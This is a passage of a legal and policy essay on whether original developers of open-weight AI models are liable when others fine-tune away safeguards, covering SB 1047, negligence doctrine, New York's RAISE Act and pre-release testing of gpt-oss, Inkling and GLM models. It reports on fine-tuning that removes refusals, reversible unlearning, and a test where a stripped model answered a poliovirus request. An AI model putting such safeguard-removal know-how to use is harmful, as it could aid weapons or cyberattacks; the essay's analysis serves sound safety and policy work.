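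Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who favored the bill, shared some of this doubt. The June text left the original developer responsible for fine-tunes that used up to about 30 percent of the original computation. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and 30 percent of that is 3.9 trillion. OpenAI said its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. The upper limit was nearly 20 million times that amount, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across that range. Not every change in behavior is dangerous, but a developer could hardly have tested every fine-tune in that range.

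A cautious company might well have withheld some harmless models, because it earns little or nothing when a university downloads one and would bear the legal risk alone. Nobody in 2024 had measured how many models would be withheld. Lofgren also cited a July 2024 report by a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models for now and not restrict them.

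### Existing negligence law

Wiener's other standard reply was that developers could already be sued. In the May letter, Wiener wrote that a person harmed by a model of any size could file a claim under the state's ordinary duty of reasonable care and try to prove it, and that the bill would make this vague duty clearer. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, published in July, Wiener (2024) went further and called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller" than what existing law imposed.

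Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was limited in practice, because contracts govern most software use and in those cases California courts bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That argument is reasonable for customers, but much weaker for victims who never had a contract with the developer or who suffered physical injury.

The firm was nevertheless right that the bill would have created new liability. Wiener was comparing the new claims with the existing ones, but the existing ones would have remained. Developers would still have faced ordinary negligence suits, and the attorney general could also have enforced a list of specific duties and sought civil penalties. Existing law does refute Li's suggestion that SB 1047 would have introduced responsibility for misuse where there had been none. It also means that the veto left judges to decide whether developers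 are liable for modified copies.

### Where each side misdescribed the bill

Andreessen Horowitz made the clearest mistake when it told Wiener that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm had read the definition of a derivative and assumed that making one created duties. But someone whose fine-tune counted as a derivative was not a developer, and the duties stayed with the original developer.

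In August, Li and Lofgren criticized the bill's "kill switch" requirement, which a June amendment had limited to models the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz disputed that the limit covered all models, because the amended definition of a full shutdown applied the control condition only to derivatives of covered models, not to the covered models themselves. But the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so even on that reading, developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

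Brooks wrote on August 23 that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, even after sophisticated attackers had spent $10 million modifying them. By then the bill's standard was reasonable care. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Li in an open letter that her account did not fit his understanding of the bill.

On the sponsors' side, Wiener claimed in his July letter that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. But according to the Assembly committee's summary, the June text also allowed suits over lesser harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener also said that, as he understood it, the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control. That is hard to reconcile with the February draft, which covered copies in the possession of any "person".

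Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill, told the House members that once someone else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, responsibility passed to them. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight* left out the minimum amount of computation that the bill also required. A $20 million fine-tune would not have reached that minimum at 2024 prices, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the model.

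Wiener's August reply also had an omission that matters more than any of these errors. It had sections on shutdown, companies leaving California and the pace of legislation, but none on Lofgren's objection that the bill would hold an original developer liable when someone else misused its technology. Wiener could have agreed that developers of the very largest models should consider what others will do with them before publishing, and defended that position. Bengio came closest to doing so.

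### What the amendments answered

Critics did get changes, some of them substantial.

| Objection | Amendment | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers would have duties | $100 million minimum for training (June) and $10 million for fine-tuning (August) | Small developers could still lose access to larger models |
| Published models would need a kill switch | Shutdown only for copies the developer controls (June) | Nothing for downloaded copies |
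| Developers could go to jail for perjury | No perjury penalty (August) | Civil penalties |
| An unelected state office would set the rules | No new office (August) | An existing agency could revise the computing thresholds |
| Nobody can give "reasonable assurance" about a model | "Reasonable care" (August) | Uncertainty about how a court would judge past precautions |
| Original developers would answer for other people's changes | Large fine-tuners become developers themselves (June) | Responsibility for everything below the threshold |

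The $10 million minimum helped original developers less than either side implied. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described it as a response to the open-source community, and it did reassure startups that a cheap fine-tune would not make them "developers". But it did nothing to relieve the original developer, because it added a condition that a fine-tuner had to meet before taking over responsibility.

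Ng accepted that some revisions, including the dollar thresholds and the removal of the perjury penalty, had made the bill "less bad". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with greatly improving the bill but still asked the Assembly to reject it. They expected it to push developers to keep their most capable models closed, and they preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed for weapons.

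### After the veto

The veto changed few minds. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024), Ng repeated that legislators should regulate applications, and he thanked LeCun, Li and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face for helping defeat the bill. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said she still wanted federal rules based on empirical data.

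Li later co-led the expert group that Newsom convened on frontier AI. Its 2025 report favored more transparency from the largest developers. This was consistent with her position in 2024, when she wrote that she was not against AI governance and offered to work with Wiener. Wiener conceded more in his next bill, SB 53, which dropped the duty to prevent harm from derivatives and relied mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

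## When a later modification counts as foreseeable

Since the veto of SB 1047, a victim who wants compensation from an original developer has had to rely mainly on tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that others cause. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Product liability might also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product, and he expects that many open releases would fall outside it.

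In a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a but-for cause of the harm and closely enough linked to it to count legally (proximate cause), and that there was damage. Foreseeability matters for duty, breach and proximate cause, but it means something slightly different in each, which is one reason people disagree about whether misuse of a model was "foreseeable".

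Suppose the victim of the hypothetical $600 million cyberattack sues the company that spent $150 million training the base model. The small firm whose $20,000 fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards can't pay, and nobody knows who the attacker is.

### Duty

Anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury generally owes other people reasonable care. But judges sometimes rule that a whole class of activity carries no such duty, even when some harm is foreseeable. Ramakrishnan quotes examples from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Some car buyers will drive badly, but courts have ruled that dealers don't have to check whether their customers have valid licenses. Selling cars is an ordinary, useful business, and judges are reluctant to send every such claim to a jury.

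A developer that publishes weights would like the same treatment, and Ramakrishnan thinks some developers should get it. One of his examples is the developer of a model that makes sending e-mail so efficient that a malware seller reaches many more computers. He thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, so that the fear of lawsuits doesn't keep useful models off the market. But some people in the industry, including Andrew Ng in a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, think the developer of a base model should never answer for its misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that position "doctrinally and normatively indefensible".

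The kind of loss also matters. Negligence law protects people against physical injury and property damage much more readily than against purely financial loss, for which it imposes a duty only in narrow circumstances. If the attack destroyed equipment or injured hospital patients, the victim has an ordinary claim. If it stopped a retailer from taking orders for a month, the developer could ask the judge to throw out most of the $600 million before the court considered the fine-tuning. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to financial loss when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, such as fraud. That might cover a model that broke into a company's systems by itself, but probably not one that only answered the attacker's questions.

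### Breach and marginal risk

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. Judges often compare the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

For example, suppose a careful developer would have estimated a 2% chance of a $600 million attack of this kind if it kept the weights private, and a 3% chance if it published them. The marginal risk of publication is one percentage point, which has an expected cost of $6 million. The developer shouldn't have to justify the other 2%, because that risk would have existed anyway. If keeping the weights private would have cost everyone concerned less than $6 million in total, publishing them was careless.

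"Everyone concerned" includes people who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over stricter rules mainly because it can take benefits to them into account. With open weights, outside researchers can study how a model works, and defenders can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. He expects that publishing a model with hacking abilities will often be justified once many similar models are available. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of the company's newest model within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan concedes that nobody yet knows whether such models will help attackers or defenders more.

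The size of the marginal risk also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If it would never have released the model, all the danger the model adds counts. If it would have sold access through its own service, only part of that danger counts, because people misuse closed models too. The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Still, Ramakrishnan thinks the marginal risk of open release "may be significant", because the safeguards are so easy to remove.

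These estimates must be ones a reasonable developer could have made at release. That is difficult because the best ways to improve a model with fine-tuning or extra software may become clear only later. Negligence law also gives developers a reason not to investigate, since a worrying test result can become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan thinks judges can't fix this problem and wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that developers look for dangers.

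### Proving that the release made the difference

The victim must next show that, more likely than not, the attack would not have happened without the breach. Whether the victim can show this depends heavily on what the developer allegedly did wrong.

Suppose the victim complains that the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests but did it badly. The small firm's fine-tune would probably have removed better refusals too, so the claim fails even if the developer's work was sloppy.

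In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) rejects the argument that safeguards on open models are pointless because people can remove them. He is right about regulation, because many users never modify a model and its refusals still work on them. But that doesn't help someone whose attacker used a modified copy. The victim would do better to argue that the developer should not have published the weights, since without them whoever modified the model would have had nothing to fine-tune.

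The developer will then reply that the attacker could have used something else. On the figures above, if 1,000 developers in separate but identical situations published their weights, about 30 attacks would follow, and about 20 of them would have happened anyway. Without more information about this attack, the chance that publication made the difference is 10 in 30, or one third. That is below 50%, so the victim loses. The chance would exceed 50% only if publication more than doubled the probability of the attack.

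So on the same numbers, a developer can be careless and yet no victim can make it pay. Publication causes a third of the attacks, at an expected cost of $6 million per developer, but each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that publication caused the attack on them.

Better evidence about the particular attack could change this. If the attacker's records show that the model found a flaw that rival tools missed, the victim no longer has to rely on averages. If they show that the attacker broke in before downloading the model, the claim fails. In the hypothetical case, nobody has found the attacker, so there may be no such records, and the victim bears the burden of proof.

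Courts have sometimes relaxed this burden. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women sue the manufacturers of a harmful drug that their mothers had taken during pregnancy, even though the women could not tell which company had made the pills. But those women knew that the drug had injured them, whereas the victim here can perhaps identify the model but doesn't know what the attacker would have done without it.

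Ramakrishnan proposes that a jury should be able to infer carelessness from a model's behavior when the model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. That would help prove breach but not causation. It also fits modified copies poorly, because a model that obeys an attacker after a third party has removed its refusals isn't obviously malfunctioning. A legislature could instead decide that certain alternative sources of the same information don't count, as SB 1047 did by barring developers from citing other covered models.

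### When a crime breaks the chain

If the victim gets this far, the developer will argue that two other parties acted between its release of the model and the loss. The firm changed the model, and the attacker used it to commit a crime.

A later crime often breaks the chain of proximate cause, but not when the possibility of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. If the manager of an apartment building loses the master key and doesn't change the locks, and a burglar then uses the key, the manager can't blame the burglar alone, since preventing burglary is the reason to look after a master key. Now suppose the manager leaves a loose brick on the stairs and an intruder hits a tenant with it. Leaving the brick there was careless because someone might trip over it. Assault is a different kind of risk, so it would probably break the chain.

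The same reasoning applies to the model. If publishing the weights was careless because criminals could use the model to attack computer networks, a criminal's attack on a network does not break the chain of causation. But if the model's only fault was giving bad medical advice, the attack is unrelated to the carelessness and the developer should not be liable for it.

The firm's role is less of an obstacle to holding the developer liable if the base model could already carry out the attack. A developer that publishes a dangerous model should expect others to remove its safeguards, by accident or on purpose. If the firm instead used its own data to train the model to attack networks, the harm may not have come from a risk that made the original release careless. The developer would then have a strong defense, unless it should have realized that cheap fine-tuning could give the model that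 ability.

A developer might also argue that the model itself was the intervening actor. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

### Whether predictable misuse is enough

The case for calling misuse foreseeable is strong, and no large developer can now claim to be surprised when someone removes a model's safeguards. MacCarthy says people can sometimes strip an open model's safeguards in minutes. He describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct, so the test shows that refusals are easy to lose, not that the model could have helped anyone make a virus. CBS News also searched for models that no longer refuse requests and found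 thousands.

The opposing view is that developers know somebody will misuse their models, just as carmakers know somebody will drive drunk, but that this doesn't mean they could have prevented a particular person's attack. Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, objected in *The Wrong Fix* that New York's RAISE Act would make developers answer for "harms they did not cause and could not control". Ramakrishnan, who supports some liability, adds that a general-purpose model has such an enormous range of foreseeable misuses that its developer has a much harder time anticipating particular ones than the developer of, say, a diagnostic tool does.

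This reply is correct, but it doesn't rebut the argument about foreseeability. If misuse is foreseeable, the developer can't escape liability just by pointing to the crime. The victim still has to prove that a reasonable precaution existed and would have prevented the loss, and the developer's best defense will often be that the victim hasn't proved this. Arguing that a third party's crime makes the developer's own precautions irrelevant is a weaker defense.

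Foreseeability depends largely on how a court describes the event. It is almost certain that someone will misuse a model, but nobody could predict that an unknown person would use a particular firm's version against a particular company in March. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, without requiring the defendant to have foreseen the details. Here a sensible description might be that criminals will use copies without safeguards to break into computer networks. That is specific enough for a developer to test for before release, but it doesn't cover every harm that a language model might contribute to.

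The developer's knowledge of the fine-tuner can also matter. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives its weights to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. He can't believe any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had reason to think the university would be careless. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't choose who gets them. It has no warning about any particular user, but it knows that some people who can download the model are people it would never have chosen. Ramakrishnan's example therefore doesn't settle the case of an open release.

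### Negligence or a stricter rule

Some scholars think victims should not have to prove carelessness at all. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for harm its model caused, no matter how careful it had been. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its model, so if it had to pay all the costs, it would withhold useful abilities. Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would address this by keeping strict liability and subsidizing the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could aim subsidies precisely enough. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused a particular piece of code its model wrote, a general subsidy wouldn't change its decision about whether the model should write that code.

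Weil and others have also proposed limiting strict liability to unusually dangerous abilities. This avoids the problem in the e-mail example, but courts have generally refused to apply the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Legislators could change that, but they would then have to decide whether finding flaws in sophisticated software is abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan argues that they could do so only by weighing risks and justifications, as courts already do in negligence cases.

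He also makes a familiar economic argument about bankruptcy. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, extra care might mean it owes nothing. The argument is convincing for the largest catastrophes, but a company that could pay the $600 million in the invented case has more reason to be careful under either rule.

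In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey object to any uniform rule. They think different uses of AI need different rules, and that treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service subject to negligence, would usually be unworkable. Ramakrishnan's article is vulnerable to this objection where it deals with modified models. He gives good reasons why negligence is flexible enough to handle misuse by others, but he says his article is not the place to work out how far a developer's liability for misuse should extend. Without settled limits, developers and victims have to find out through lawsuits how far that liability goes.

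Strict liability would also do little for the victim in the hypothetical case. The victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, but would still have to prove that the model caused the loss, which was the hardest part of the claim.

### Models given away for free

Developers of open models sometimes suggest that the rules should be different for them because they give their work away. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science, rejects this in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026). He argues that the case for exempting open source rests on charitable immunity, a discredited theory that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do. In his view, a gift to the public can be generous and valuable without relieving the giver of the duty to take care.

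Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, giving food away instead of selling it did not change liability. But open-source software has long escaped liability in practice. Choi attributes this partly to ideology and license terms, and partly to the difficulty of enforcing the law against unpaid, scattered and often anonymous contributors. These obstacles hardly apply to a company that spends $150 million on a model and publishes it under its own name.

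Choi's history can also be used against him. Legislatures gave donors of food and blood some protection because they wanted people to keep donating. A defender of open models could accept everything he says about judges and then ask legislators for similar protection. David Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would grant it only for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions, and would otherwise hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns of a series of reforms that "would chill open model development at the frontier".

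The comparison with food works best when the danger was in the base model from the start, because a charity that gives away contaminated soup made the harmful thing itself. If the small firm added the dangerous ability, the developer is more like a charity that gave away good soup that someone else then contaminated.

Choi's and Ramakrishnan's positions are compatible, though they seem to disagree about whether public benefits matter. Choi argues that the benefits don't remove the duty to take care, and Ramakrishnan argues that they affect how much care is reasonable. A developer could owe a duty and still have acted reasonably because the release did so much good. But if Choi is right, a developer can't win simply because the model was free.

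### Rulings on suppliers of underlying models

The closest case so far is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been using its Character.AI chatbot. She also sued Google, alleging that the underlying technology came from Google and that Google had helped build it into the product. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case and allowed her to pursue Google as the maker of a component, deciding only that her allegations, if true, could support a claim.

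No jury considered whether the allegations were true. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so there was no finding that Google was responsible. The settlement doesn't bind other courts.

The case only weakly supports the victim of the cyberattack. Garcia alleged that Google had taken part in making the product, whereas the original developer in the invented case had never heard of the small firm. A California case that Ramakrishnan cites, O'Neil v. Crane Co. (2012), is closer on this point. It involved pumps and valves on a Navy ship and other companies' asbestos products. The state's Supreme Court refused to hold the makers of the pumps and valves liable in strict liability or negligence, partly because manufacturers probably couldn't insure against the unknowable risks of every product that someone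 might use with their own.

A developer of open weights would rely heavily on O'Neil. The victim would answer that the pumps in that case were not defective and the danger came from somebody else's product, whereas a model able to attack a network was already dangerous when the developer released it. That answer works only if the small firm did no more than remove the safeguards.

### New York's intervening-actor test

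Legislators can also write their own rule about intervening actors. The version of New York's RAISE Act that both houses passed in June 2025 includes one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators later rewrite much of it.

The June bill made large developers put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from releasing a model that created such a risk. Harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted would count as the result of the developer's activities only if three conditions held:

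- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm
- the actor's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it

The invented case would not reach these conditions. The bill would have covered the base model, assuming the $150 million was all computing cost, because it used the same size thresholds as SB 1047. But it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and the attack did only $600 million. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal "with no meaningful human intervention".

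Suppose the damage was $1.2 billion, and the attacker gave the model a target and left it to run. A court would first have to decide whether choosing the target was meaningful human intervention. If it was, the harm would not count. Otherwise, the attacker could still be an intervening actor, and the three conditions would matter.

The developer's release was probably a substantial factor if the base model already had the ability to attack, but may not have been if the firm added that ability. Courts have used "substantial factor" partly for cases where the but-for test gives strange results, such as when two fires merge and either alone would have burned the house down. A state lawyer could therefore argue that the release was a substantial factor even if a rival model would have worked just as well.

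The word "probable" in the second condition would be harder to apply. On the figures used earlier, publication left a 3% chance of an attack like this one, which few people would call probable. But it was very probable that somebody would remove the safeguards and use the model for some kind of hacking, so the result again depends on how the court describes the conduct. The bill also refers to a single actor, although this case involves two, and doesn't specify whether the firm's conduct and the attacker's must both be probable.

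The third condition is the hardest to apply to open weights, because no known safeguard would reliably have survived the firm's fine-tune. If "security measures" include keeping the weights private, the state can easily meet the condition. If they don't, the developer can argue that nothing would have worked, and a lack of good safeguards would strengthen its defense. The bill's ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk suggests the first reading, but not conclusively, because the bill used the same three conditions to define the harm the ban covered.

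Even if all three were met, only the attorney general could sue under the bill, for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. To get any money, the victim would still have had to bring an ordinary negligence claim, which the bill did not change.

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate bill had a single condition, that the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the actor to inflict the harm. This is close to a test of marginal risk. Raising the probability of an attack from 2% to 3% makes it 50% more likely, which a court might well call substantial, even though a victim relying on the same figures would fail to prove but-for cause. The June version dropped that comparison and added conditions on foreseeability and prevention, and both changes mostly helped developers.

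The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) would instead make developers strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be negligent or criminal in a human adult. The bill makes an exception for conduct that the user intended, or that resulted from negligence by the user or by anyone who fine-tuned or otherwise modified the system. The attacker in the invented case intended the attack, so the developer would not be strictly liable for it, no matter how easy its model had been to misuse.

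## What the original developer controls before release

Anyone suing the original developer over a modified open-weight model has to name something the developer should have done differently. Nearly everything it could have done had to happen before release, while it still controlled the model. Defenders of open models argue that losing that control limits the developer's responsibility, while critics think it makes the developer answerable for the release itself.

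### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that people should answer for the choices they control. Developers control how they train a model and whether they release it. Companies that build products on it control which data and tools it can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. The owner of a fraudulent website that runs on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws in its code.

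Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, likewise wants obligations to reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control". He cites a 2025 California law that required operating-system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup. Volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may not have user accounts, so legislators later excluded anyone who distributes an operating system under a license that lets people copy and change it.

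This is a good argument against making developers monitor downloaded copies, but a weak one against making them test a model before release. The Linux volunteers had nothing to attach an age check to, whereas a company that spends $150 million training a model has the only copy until release and can afford to test it. Slater himself lists safety testing among the precautions that open projects can take.

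The main reply to the control argument is that publishing the weights is itself an exercise of control, and the developer's last. If responsibility depended on who had control when the harm occurred, a developer could escape responsibility by giving up control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible.

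Buytaert accepts much of this. He writes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release "could be the last moment ...". But he would let a government block publication only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had made catastrophe that much easier.

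But his test is for banning a release. A court hearing a damages claim could find that a developer was careless to publish a model without deciding that the government should have banned it. His definition of catastrophe also leaves out ordinary fraud and abuse, and perhaps a $600 million cyberattack.

### What the model learns

The first of these choices is what data to train on. If a developer filters out documents about a dangerous subject, removing the model's refusals won't reveal knowledge it never acquired. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defenses. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models that developers had patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

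The direct cost of filtering training data can be low. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, which would be under $1.5 million for a $150 million model. But the filter also removed many harmless documents. A mistake can cost far more, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

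Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without halving those datasets, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be least useful for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user gives it.

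Filtering training data could matter in court because a fine-tuner who removes a model's refusals doesn't restore what was filtered out. A victim therefore has a better argument against a developer for leaving weapons research in the training data than for training refusals badly, at least if the fine-tuner had no way to add that research themselves.

Developers can also try to make safeguards in the weights survive further training, but the results so far are discouraging. Tse and colleagues report that methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have tended to hide it rather than erase it, and that researchers have reversed leading methods with very little extra training. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more burdensome.

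Making safeguards more expensive to remove would still help. If removing them had cost $2 million instead of $20,000, the small firm in the hypothetical case could hardly have done it by accident.

### Testing for what a fine-tuner could do

A developer also chooses which dangerous abilities to look for, and whether to test the model as released or after hostile fine-tuning. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider later modification. Tse and colleagues call tests with hostile fine-tuning a "necessary step" before an open-weight release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testing reduces harm only if the developer is prepared to change the model, delay its release or keep the weights private when the results are bad.

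OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are the most detailed public example. Wallace and colleagues, all OpenAI researchers, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not have built a comparable one from scratch. They acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version until it almost never refused harmful requests, without losing general ability. They trained a second to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and a third on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, keeping the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

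OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The comparison with o3 therefore showed roughly how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, while the comparison with the open-weight models showed how much its release would add to what people could already download.

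The version of gpt-oss modified to be more dangerous in biology beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology benchmarks. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model. The version modified for hacking did worse than o3 on every test and only slightly better than the original gpt-oss. No model could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

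OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the worsened model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also decided that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because at least one existing model came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release, though they concede that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability.

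The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably erred on the side of caution by overstating its lead. But their fine-tuning of gpt-oss may have fallen short of what a determined attacker could achieve, since they had little specialized data, used simple tools and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also warn that comparing each release with the last could let small steps add up to a very dangerous model.

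An outside review by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds some reasons for doubt. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR counted five of the six urgent ones as implemented. The sixth was for clear criteria for reaching High, and OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but did not publish them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

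The tests also did not cover every kind of fine-tuner. OpenAI's assumptions left out METR's example of a biology startup that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result for others to develop further. The small firm's $20,000 fine-tune was well within the budget OpenAI imagined for an attacker, but a $20 million project would have exceeded it. OpenAI was right to assume that somebody would remove the refusals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after release, though this doesn't show that any of them caused harm.

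### Other open-weight releases

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Özcan and colleagues say that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

In another example, the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested the weapons knowledge and hacking ability of versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that these versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release.

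This exercise was probably less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but doesn't say it trained them to be better at biology or hacking. It also reports its conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the results were. A small firm that accidentally removed a model's refusals would produce something like Thinking Machines' test version, but a skilled attacker might produce something worse.

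Tests finished after a model's weights are published cannot affect the decision to publish them. The Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished its assessment on July 8 and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. By then, people had been able to download the weights for 22 days.

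Z.ai announced a two-week delay to its next model, GLM-5.3, to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and GLM-5.3 beat leading American closed models on one hacking benchmark. Z.ai's partners tested the model in controlled settings. But Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly with Z.ai, don't mention hostile fine-tuning in their account of the release. If Z.ai did not do it, it skipped a step that its own framework now describes as necessary.

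### Staged access and the decision to publish

Z.ai's delay is an example of staged access, in which a developer lets selected people use a model before everyone else. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects.

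Early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, and it burdens the developer little if the delay is short. But defenders still have to repair the flaws they find, and two weeks is not long to repair thousands of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organizations register before using their strongest hacking models.

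Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence, from limited access through the developer's own service, to monitored access for everyone, and perhaps eventually to open weights. Each stage gives the developer more evidence about misuse but also lets more people misuse the model. The company admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

Keeping the weights private is more effective, because others then have no copy to fine-tune. It also has the largest downside, since universities, small firms and defenders can't get a copy either.

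How much harm a developer prevents by withholding a model depends on what else people can download. Withholding a weaker model the day after Z.ai published GLM-5.2 would have prevented very little misuse.

### How common practice becomes reasonable care

Negligence law has no official list of precautions for AI developers, so a jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Evidence of industry practice helps the jury decide. A developer that skips a precaution most others take will have to explain why, while following common practice is a useful defense.

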